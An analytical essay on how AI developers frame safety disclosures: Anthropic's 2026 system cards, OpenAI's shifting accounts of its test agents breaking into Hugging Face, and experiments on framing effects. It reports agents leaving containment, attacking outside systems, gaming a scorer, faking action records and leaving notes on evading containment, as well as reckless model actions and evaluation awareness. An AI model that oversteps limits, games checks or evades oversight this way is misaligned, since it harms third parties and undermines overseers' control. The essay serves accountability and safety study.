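Readers of this part of the card knew the measure existed, but users could not tell when it was active. A researcher who got a poor answer might have blamed the model's abilities. An outside evaluator could have published scores for a model that Anthropic had deliberately weakened.

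Two days after the release, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one. Its apps now send requests that trigger the safeguard to an Opus model and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they choose to switch to another model. A headline listed in Willison's *13 posts tagged “claude-mythos”* (2026) described this as Anthropic walking back a policy that could have "sabotaged" AI researchers. The card's changelog records the new behaviour but does not mention that the original safeguard was hidden. Simula's article criticizes the hidden version without mentioning the change.

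### Scores that outsiders could not reproduce

Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores in the card. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods or very large computing budgets. Others used settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public.

Even simple tests of Fable 5 were hard to interpret because its safeguards sometimes blocked harmless benchmark questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) explains that evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get, including refusals and answers from Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in the company's index to Opus 4.8.

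Suppose Fable 5 would have solved 80% of those tasks and Opus 4.8 solves 60%. Using the Opus answers lowers the score by 1.6 points, and counting them all as failures lowers it by 6.4. Two careful evaluators could therefore publish clearly different scores for the same model. When Simula published its article, nobody could run such tests on either model, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export-control order.

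Simula found similar obstacles in the OpenAI and Google cards. It credited Anthropic with giving more information than either company on comparisons with other models and on contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data. But it criticized Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination.

The researchers found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem was common to the leading developers. The article does not identify the GPT-5.5 results or give figures, so readers can't judge how similar the two cases are. It does make clear that Anthropic's card is not evidence that only Anthropic's models were getting worse.

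### The summer's incidents and later cards

The most serious incidents of that summer involved a problem that Anthropic had mentioned in the summary, where it wrote that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. The word "still" suggests little had changed. But on page 132, Anthropic called the model's behaviour in a test of destructive actions "an apparent regression", because its destructive actions tended to have a larger impact and more often bypassed safety guardrails.

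In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test with live internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that the company had described the underlying alignment problems in earlier system cards.

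The company had described this kind of behaviour, but later acknowledged that its audits had not revealed how severe it could be. In June, readers who reached page 133 would have learned that destructive actions occurred in 1–2% of coding sessions, but they would have had little reason to expect unsanctioned actions in about one run in five of a different test.

Anthropic has also changed its overall rating of alignment risk, the danger from a model acting against its developer's intentions. In the June summary, Anthropic first rated this risk "low". Two weeks later it corrected the rating to "very low" to match the body of the card. In the summary of the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk "low" and described the safeguard results as mixed. Someone who had read only the uncorrected June summary would have seen no change in September, although Anthropic had raised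 its rating.

Regular readers can miss gradual changes too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, explained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that he now focuses on what is new. A reader who does this can easily overlook a worse score on a familiar test, especially if the summary does not mention it.

In the November card for the 5.2 models, Anthropic reported internal signs in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

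Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, and the model's awareness of being tested prevented all misconduct in 43% of them. The rate in the other 57% would then be about 1.75%, a better guide to real use. But awareness can also make a model behave worse. In the vending-machine simulation, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

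## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026: successive accounts of one incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. To judge how OpenAI presented this incident, readers have to compare documents published over six weeks, whereas readers of the Fable 5 card could compare Anthropic's summary with the pages it summarized.

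Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, before it knew whose agents had broken in. OpenAI took responsibility five days later in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), which it updated on July 28 and 29. On August 5, two OpenAI employees gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) sets out the dates from a video of the talk.

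On August 26, OpenAI published a long technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, published the results of an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | Hugging Face, July 16 | OpenAI, July 21–29 | OpenAI's talk, August 5 | OpenAI, August 26 | METR and Redwood, August 26 |
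|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face, earlier that week | Hugging Face on its own servers; OpenAI "internally", with no date | OpenAI found an attack on itself on July 19 and the link to Hugging Face on July 20 | The same, after asking Hugging Face on July 17 whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Outside the scope |
| Agents | An automated system, with over 17,000 recorded actions | "A combination of OpenAI models" | Many agents sharing a message board | Agents running on two models, mainly an internal research model | About 1,200 communicating, about 700 attacking |
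| Motive | None given | Getting the test's solutions | Getting past tasks they were stuck on, some of them impossible | Looking up solutions, and satisfying a scorer | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |
| Earlier signs | None known | None mentioned | From May, with an outage on July 4 | Also a staff observation in late May and an alert on June 27 | Mostly outside the scope |
| Damage | Some internal datasets and credentials | Test solutions and credentials; four accounts on other services | Also control of an OpenAI computing cluster | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; four private code repositories copied | Outside the scope |

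### Who noticed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, cut the agents off on July 13 and reported the attack to law enforcement. In its July 21 post, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its servers. But OpenAI ended a paragraph about how the models got into those servers by writing that its own security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI had caught its agents breaking into Hugging Face.

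The later accounts give a different sequence. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, but nothing at the time connected this to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to its own break-in, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible for that break-in. The attack OpenAI's team discovered internally was a different one, which they found six days after Hugging Face had stopped the first.

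### Seven hundred agents out of tens of thousands

The early accounts did not show how many agents took part. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published in late July, described a single agent from a single run, according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026). METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

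OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. If there were 20,000, then 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face, and if there were 80,000, fewer than 1% did. METR could not publish a more exact figure because OpenAI had redacted some of the quantities to protect its intellectual property. Among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90% took part. A company that runs many agents at once would need to know both the overall rate and the rate among agents that had found each other.

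Estimates of the message board's size also depend on what people count. According to noze, reports of the Black Hat talk put it at hundreds of thousands of messages, while METR counted a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR's copy of the board held 1.2 million entries because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The talk also covered a longer period than METR did. Differences in units and dates probably explain more of the gap than disagreement about the facts.

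### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

In July, OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", the hacking test they were taking, and had entered Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag.

METR read the agents' written reasoning and came to a different view of their motive. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already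 had.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, which was part of the problem. OpenAI disclosed in August that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This supports METR's explanation, because an agent that considers its task impossible has little reason to look for a legitimate solution to steal.

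OpenAI gave both explanations in its August post. It called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and several paragraphs later described agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because they expected the scorer to reject it. The search for solutions may explain why the agents first looked at outside services, and the scorer may explain why so many joined the attack. But someone who stopped reading after the first explanation would still believe what OpenAI had said in July.

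The agents' motive matters for safety. A developer who thinks they wanted answers will hide the answers better, but one who thinks they were trying to mislead a scorer also has to ask whether it can trust the records it uses to supervise them. METR found faked records of what an agent had done in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small trials of the technique, and METR saw only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people as well as automated checks.

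The incomplete early accounts also affected how reporters described the agents. On July 29, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and might not have considered its work cheating. According to METR, many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but continued.

### What OpenAI could not yet know, and what it left out

OpenAI published its first account one day after connecting its agents to the break-in, and it called the findings preliminary. It could not have known by then how many agents had taken part and had little basis for judging why. Even two weeks later, staff were using AI to search more than 7 billion log entries, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned 'collective attacks' via secret 'message board'* (2026). The first 285 or so transcripts that METR received turned out to hold only about 30% of the relevant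 activity. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for giving no numbers in July, but it did introduce a motive with the confident phrase "all evidence suggests" after one day.

OpenAI has a weaker excuse for leaving out the earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other notes in an internal software store since May, and on May 26 they used the store to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. On June 27, an alert led security staff to the notes, and those on call decided the test could continue. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI fixed the flaw, deleted the notes and restarted its security tests on July 7, believing the problem was solved, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems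 before Hugging Face* (2026).

All of this had happened before July 21. On July 20, OpenAI's responders had also disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages, though the company may not have understood their purpose until later. Yet in its July 21 post, OpenAI mentioned neither a message board nor an earlier incident, and wrote that its tests run in "a highly isolated environment".

OpenAI explained in its technical report that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not known about the message board or the significance of the messages. A large company can easily fail to connect what two of its teams know, especially within a day. But people inside OpenAI knew about the July 5 incident, and the company had already reported the flaw to the software's maker. It could have told the public in one sentence that agents had caused an earlier security incident, without revealing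 anything useful to an attacker.

The updates of July 28 and 29 also omitted the message board, and haste doesn't explain that omission. By then Reuters had reported that an OpenAI agent had left notes explaining how to escape the company's constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face break-in. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* quoted the story and asked OpenAI for details, which the company gave about a week later.

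OpenAI wrote in its July 28 update that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face". This was accurate mainly because it was narrowly worded. One of the two models involved was a research prototype, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, although the version in the test ran with reduced safeguards. The technical report later revealed that a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, had used material left by other agents to regain control of OpenAI's own software store. This did not involve Hugging Face, so the July statement remained true, but a customer who read it would probably have concluded that the problem was confined to a laboratory prototype.

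OpenAI first described the message board in public at Black Hat. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, pointed out that companies typically give such details in a blog post or written report. OpenAI said it had accepted the organizers' invitation because the incident was complex and it was important to share what the company had learned. The talk gave outsiders the most important facts three weeks before the written report. But until the video came out the next day, people who had not attended had to rely on attendees' reports, some of which disagreed about dates.

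### The June alert in the August documents

The August documents were far more open, but the short summary post still left out one of the worst facts, which was that security staff had traced an alert to the message board on June 27 and let the test go on. The post says that a team noticed odd behaviour in late May, but its timeline of 16 events, from the first note in May to the discovery in July, has no entry for June 27. Reporters found the omitted fact in the technical report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave it a prominent place.

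In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it wrote that they "should have" done so. By writing "should", OpenAI admitted a fault rather than only describing a possibility. The post is therefore more candid on this point, although the report is more candid about the facts. Several news stories quoted only the "could" wording.

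The post also included reassurance. OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had since improved the monitor specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A monitor adjusted this way will naturally do well on the same incident, and its performance on a different one is much less certain. OpenAI also reported that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. As with its 65% reduction in bad responses to users in distress, OpenAI gave no starting rate, so readers can't tell how many attacks would remain.

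### "Partner to address", "rogue" and "warning shot"

In its July headline, OpenAI wrote that the two companies "partner to address" a "security incident during model evaluation". They did cooperate, and the post ends with a grateful quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. But "partner" is an unusual word for the company whose agents broke into the other. "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test" would have been shorter and would have told readers who did what. OpenAI did name its models as the cause in the first paragraph, after a sentence predicting that such attacks would become more common.

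The headline influenced even sceptical coverage. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, which was largely about OpenAI's framing, began by reporting that the companies had "announced a new partnership".

In the same article, Johannes Klingebiel, who researches media in Bavaria, objected to talk of AI "going rogue". He took the message to be "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in its July post, but journalists did, as in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, and Klingebiel may have been reacting partly to them. Dubach also argued against the word in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and wanted readers to distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted.

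Klingebiel's criticism still fits the July post, even without the word. In describing what happened, OpenAI attributes nearly every action to the models, which "identified", "inferred" and "searched". It presents its own decisions mostly as conditions of the test, such as the reduced safeguards, and doesn't mention anyone at the company missing a warning or deciding to continue. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the real story was that OpenAI had lowered the guardrails, used inadequate isolation and failed to watch the models closely enough to stop them. The August documents supported most of this. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for models' reasoning had not been running on these tests, and it described the decision of June 27.

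Describing only the company's mistakes would also be misleading. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a test program in a specified way. It had not asked them to attack anyone else, and had told them in the instructions that other approaches would fail. In reasoning quoted by both OpenAI and METR, an agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. Readers need to know this to understand the danger. An account shifts blame when it describes the model's choices in detail and leaves out the choices people made.

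By August 26, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot", "for us and for the world", a much graver description than "security incident". In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the incident should never have occurred. One of the outside investigators independently called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Still, a warning shot is normally fired on purpose and hits nobody, whereas OpenAI had lost control of its agents and they had harmed another company. The words "for the world", like OpenAI's remark that other companies' models would soon be as capable, also presented the incident as a lesson for the whole industry. The remark may well be true, but other companies had not run this test. In the same week, OpenAI helped rally support for the industry's open letter on AI-powered attacks, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries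 from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Within about a month, OpenAI had gone from being apologetic about its own accident to being a leading voice in the campaign to prevent more of them.

### The charge of a publicity stunt

Hutchins called the July post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because OpenAI could show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible, and Hugging Face could promote open, collaborative safety. Some people on social media dismissed the attack itself as marketing.

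Casey Newton called the idea that the break-in was a marketing stunt "ridiculous" in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, they had hacked one of its partners, the company had failed to notice for days, and law enforcement was involved. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, as the column discloses.) The order of events supports Newton's view. Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to the authorities before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, so a staged attack would have required Hugging Face to mislead the authorities as well as the public.

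Newton also responded to two other arguments for dismissing the event. Some people said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions. Newton thought they were arguing about definitions, and that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. Others said the models were only imitating hacker stories from their training data. He answered that a company whose data is being stolen won't much care where the idea came from, and that if fiction about dangerous AI helps to produce dangerous AI, that is a reason to worry more.

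Newton conceded "a slightly stronger version" of the marketing charge, in which OpenAI used a real failure to advertise its models' abilities. Newton doubted that any benefit would outweigh the risk, and the incident soon hurt the company. By August 7, Forlini (2026) was describing it as a PR crisis that was costing OpenAI millions. OpenAI paused some training and delayed Astra. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

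But a company can lose money on an incident and still try to benefit from describing it. In its July post, OpenAI included a chart of how well models such as GPT-5.6 Sol did in British hacking tests, said the incident showed that these abilities carried over to the real world, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Newton was right about the event, but Hutchins and Ceylan were right about the tone of the post, which was a disclosure and, in places, an advertisement.

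OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and the models' abilities "state-of-the-art", but these words don't commit it to anything. A formal risk classification would have been more useful to readers. Newton reported that some safety experts thought the models had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, which would oblige the company to stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model at that level must be able to find and build working attacks on many well-defended, critical systems without human help. One campaign against a few systems doesn't clearly meet that definition, so the experts may have been wrong. OpenAI did not answer when Newton asked, and on July 28 it said that its safety committees would consider the matter after the review. In August it wrote that models in the Astra class "may have cyber-critical capabilities",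 and by then it had paused some training.

### An investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI brought in outsiders quickly and gave them more access than most companies have. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and read agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credit for the analysis.

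OpenAI defined the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. This left out the first signs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until July 19. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's response. The investigators answered seven questions, mostly about the agents: what they did, why, whether they worked together and whether they hid anything. (OpenAI had asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed, and METR's answer was that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.)

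These limits have the same effect that Klingebiel attributed to the word "rogue". The outside report describes what the agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's account of what people at the company knew and decided. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. The two reports appeared on the same day, so readers might easily have assumed that one confirmed the other.

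OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private draft had more than 100 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't see the cuts to judge their effect themselves.

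OpenAI commented on more than secrets, and METR disclosed that it had changed "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Changes of emphasis and tone are framing, and readers cannot tell what the earlier versions were like.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident. They wrote in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions. This worry gives an evaluator a reason to soften its language even if nobody asks it to. Few evaluators admit this, but METR is probably not the only one affected.

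METR got more access because it kept writing down what it lacked. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and first provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. METR noted in its drafts that these held only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI checked, got a similar result and invited the team back to look at nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some it had already seen. METR estimated that the final set covered slightly over 90% of the activity on the message board. It found the faked records of agents' actions, one of its three main findings, only on this last visit.

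Another weakness was that the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in the six days available. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, it summarized a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR wrote that it had noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

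METR's alarming findings are more reliable than its reassuring ones. OpenAI had little reason to want the public to learn that 700 agents had joined an attack or that some had faked records, so its influence probably doesn't explain these findings. METR's explanation of the motive also differed from the one OpenAI had given in July and partly repeated in August. But the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends on searches by a model that might have overlooked or played down the evidence. METR acknowledged that its searches could not rule out stronger examples.

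Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report still omitted the exact instructions given to the agents and contained none of the code that Hugging Face had included in its own report. METR described the instructions but did not print them. Delangue had asked OpenAI to release redacted records of the agents' activity, which would have let other researchers test METR's account of the agents' motive.

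### Anthropic's incidents

Within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, as Axios noted in August. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* described OpenAI's admission as having prompted theirs.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, separate from the one the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

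The false instructions partly excuse Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's agents had no such excuse. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its account therefore includes both a mistake in the set-up and a fault in the models, whereas OpenAI's July post focused on the models. Anthropic's title is as bland as OpenAI's, though. "Recent cybersecurity incidents" could refer to attacks on Anthropic, and it does not indicate that Claude was the intruder.

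Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic found its incidents by checking old tests after OpenAI's announcement or had known about them earlier. Either way, disclosure hurt Anthropic less than it had after the blackmail test in 2025, when Anthropic alone got the bad headlines for a problem that its competitors' models shared. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity, and another company's admission looked like part of a pattern.

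Anthropic, assessing its own models, reported that it had found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. One reason for caution is that METR found the faked records at OpenAI only after the company had given it more than four times as many transcripts.

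## Experiments on how wording changes readers' judgement of risk

At least one news story described a "new partnership" after OpenAI's July 2026 headline about partnering with Hugging Face, but we can't tell from the story how many readers concluded that the break-in was minor. Researchers measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning people different versions of a text and comparing their answers. Few have run such experiments on statements by AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, official statistics and general news about AI.

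These experiments use different scales, but Cohen's d expresses their results in a common unit. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a d of 0.5, a random person from the group with the higher average scores above a random person from the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

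### Lives saved and lives lost

The standard example of equivalence framing is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). In it, 72% of people preferred the certain option to a gamble when that option was described in lives saved, but only 22% did when it was described in deaths.

The psychologist David Mandel suggested that much of this gap came from readers taking "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with more precise wording in *Exactly* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, and still found the effect.

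The original experiment probably overstated the size of the effect. Many Labs researchers repeated 13 well-known experiments across 36 laboratories in 11 countries, and ten of the effects held up, according to BITSS's *A replication example*. The disease problem was one of the ten, but its effect size (Cohen's d) was about 0.6, roughly half the original. That is equivalent to about 63% of one group choosing the certain option and 37% of the other. The project's main paper, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, concluded that whether an effect replicated depended more on the effect itself than on the sample or setting. This is some reason to expect the same effect in readers of AI reports.

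But the disease problem measures which gamble people prefer, not how big they think a danger is, and readers of a system card rarely have to choose between a certain loss and a gamble. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) nevertheless applies framing research to government decision-makers. It advises developers to state risks negatively, as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, partly because patients accept a drug more readily when told the chance of having no side effects. That evidence is about patients, not officials, and the advice replaces one slant with another, which a developer could avoid by giving both numbers together.

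### Favourable write-ups of null results

Medical journals offer a closer parallel to AI safety reports. For *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), the epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and colleagues went through 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 with a clear main outcome and no significant difference in it. They looked for "spin", meaning reporting that makes the treatment look beneficial despite that result or distracts readers from it, whatever the motive.

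Of these 72 reports, 42 (58%) had spin in the abstract's conclusion, half had it in the main text's conclusion, and 18% had it in the title. In 17 abstracts, the conclusion covered only the treatment's effectiveness. With just 72 reports, the true share with spin in the abstract's conclusion could be from 46% to 70%, but even the lower figure is high for peer-reviewed research.

*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found that spin was still common in reports of trials for myeloma, a blood cancer, and that failing to meet the main outcome was the only independent predictor of it. More than a quarter of the reports also had no sample size calculation, which readers need to tell whether a treatment was ineffective or the trial was too small.

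These percentages don't apply to AI companies, because a drug's developer hopes for a positive result, while an AI developer testing for a dangerous ability usually hopes to find nothing. Spin in a drug trial makes a null result look like a benefit. The equivalent for an AI company is to present an inconclusive test as evidence of safety, as Reflection did with Beam.

Boutron's team then tested whether spin affects specialists. For *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), they chose abstracts of cancer trials with null results. Each abstract had spin in its conclusion, and the team wrote a second version without it. They randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an original abstract and 150 to read a rewritten one. Many of these clinicians ran trials or reviewed grants.

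Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. This is a d of about 0.25, and the confidence interval runs from almost zero (0.07 points) to 1.35 points. They also rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. Some may have sensed that the abstract oversold the treatment, but on average they still rated it more beneficial.

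Spin affected patients and carers much more than clinicians. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"* tested news stories about drug research and found differences of 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points (d of roughly 0.7 to 0.9). The effect was largest for stories about late-stage randomized trials. Some of the gap between patients and clinicians may be due to the material, since a news story can contain more spin than an abstract. Still, a technical reviewer and an ordinary reader may well react very differently to the same slanted summary of an AI safety test.

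### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

AI companies often leave out the margin of error, and they might fear that readers will trust them less if they include it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. Some participants read a single number, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also read either a numerical range or a sentence saying that the number was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

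| Effect compared with a number alone, four experiments pooled (d) | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain readers thought the number was | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range reduced trust very little, and the vague caveat reduced it noticeably more. People's existing views on immigration, the most contested topic, affected how far they trusted the number but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. In a field experiment on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of a real story about unemployment. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but the researchers found no significant effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and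 colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern for Covid-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people.

A small loss of trust in an uncertain number isn't necessarily bad. Readers who had not considered that a figure might be uncertain are right to trust it less when they learn that it is, as van der Bles and colleagues pointed out.

People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure was about as certain as did people who read the number alone. A company that calls its figures estimates therefore tells most readers little about how far off they might be. OpenAI did more with its ChatGPT distress figures, warning that small differences in measurement could matter, but it gave no range. On this evidence, a range would probably have reduced readers' trust less than the verbal warning did.

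A range alone may not show readers how uncertain a number is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, or changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot", people did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. The range in Active Site's laboratory trial ran from 0.69 to 2.4 times, so readers would need a sentence explaining that AI might have made novices less successful or more than doubled their success.

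Applying these results to AI companies requires caution for two reasons. The statistics came from official bodies with no product to sell, and readers may interpret a wide range from a company as evasion. Readers' reactions also vary widely. In earlier studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

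None of these experiments compared a percentage with a head count, so they can't show how much it mattered whether people read OpenAI's figures on distressed ChatGPT users as percentages or head counts.

### Warnings about catastrophe

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were or how much they would matter.

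Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were inconsistent. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which was not significant. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

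This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people who worry more about extinction worry less about everything else. But people can rate several dangers highly at once, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, so they don't rule out a slower shift in what newspapers cover or politicians work on.

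Alarming texts can also affect how people see safety tests. When Hou and colleagues compared human-like and plain descriptions of AI, they gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe. The second result is less certain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. If it holds, a company that publishes a frightening test result may weaken people's confidence in testing generally.

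*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. Those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them. The paper interprets this as a sign that they were updating their beliefs, but a persuasive, misleading talk could have the same effect. The survey had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event are unlikely to be typical.

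Campaigners have run their own tests of which warnings work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children worked best and warnings about existential risk worked worst. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely.

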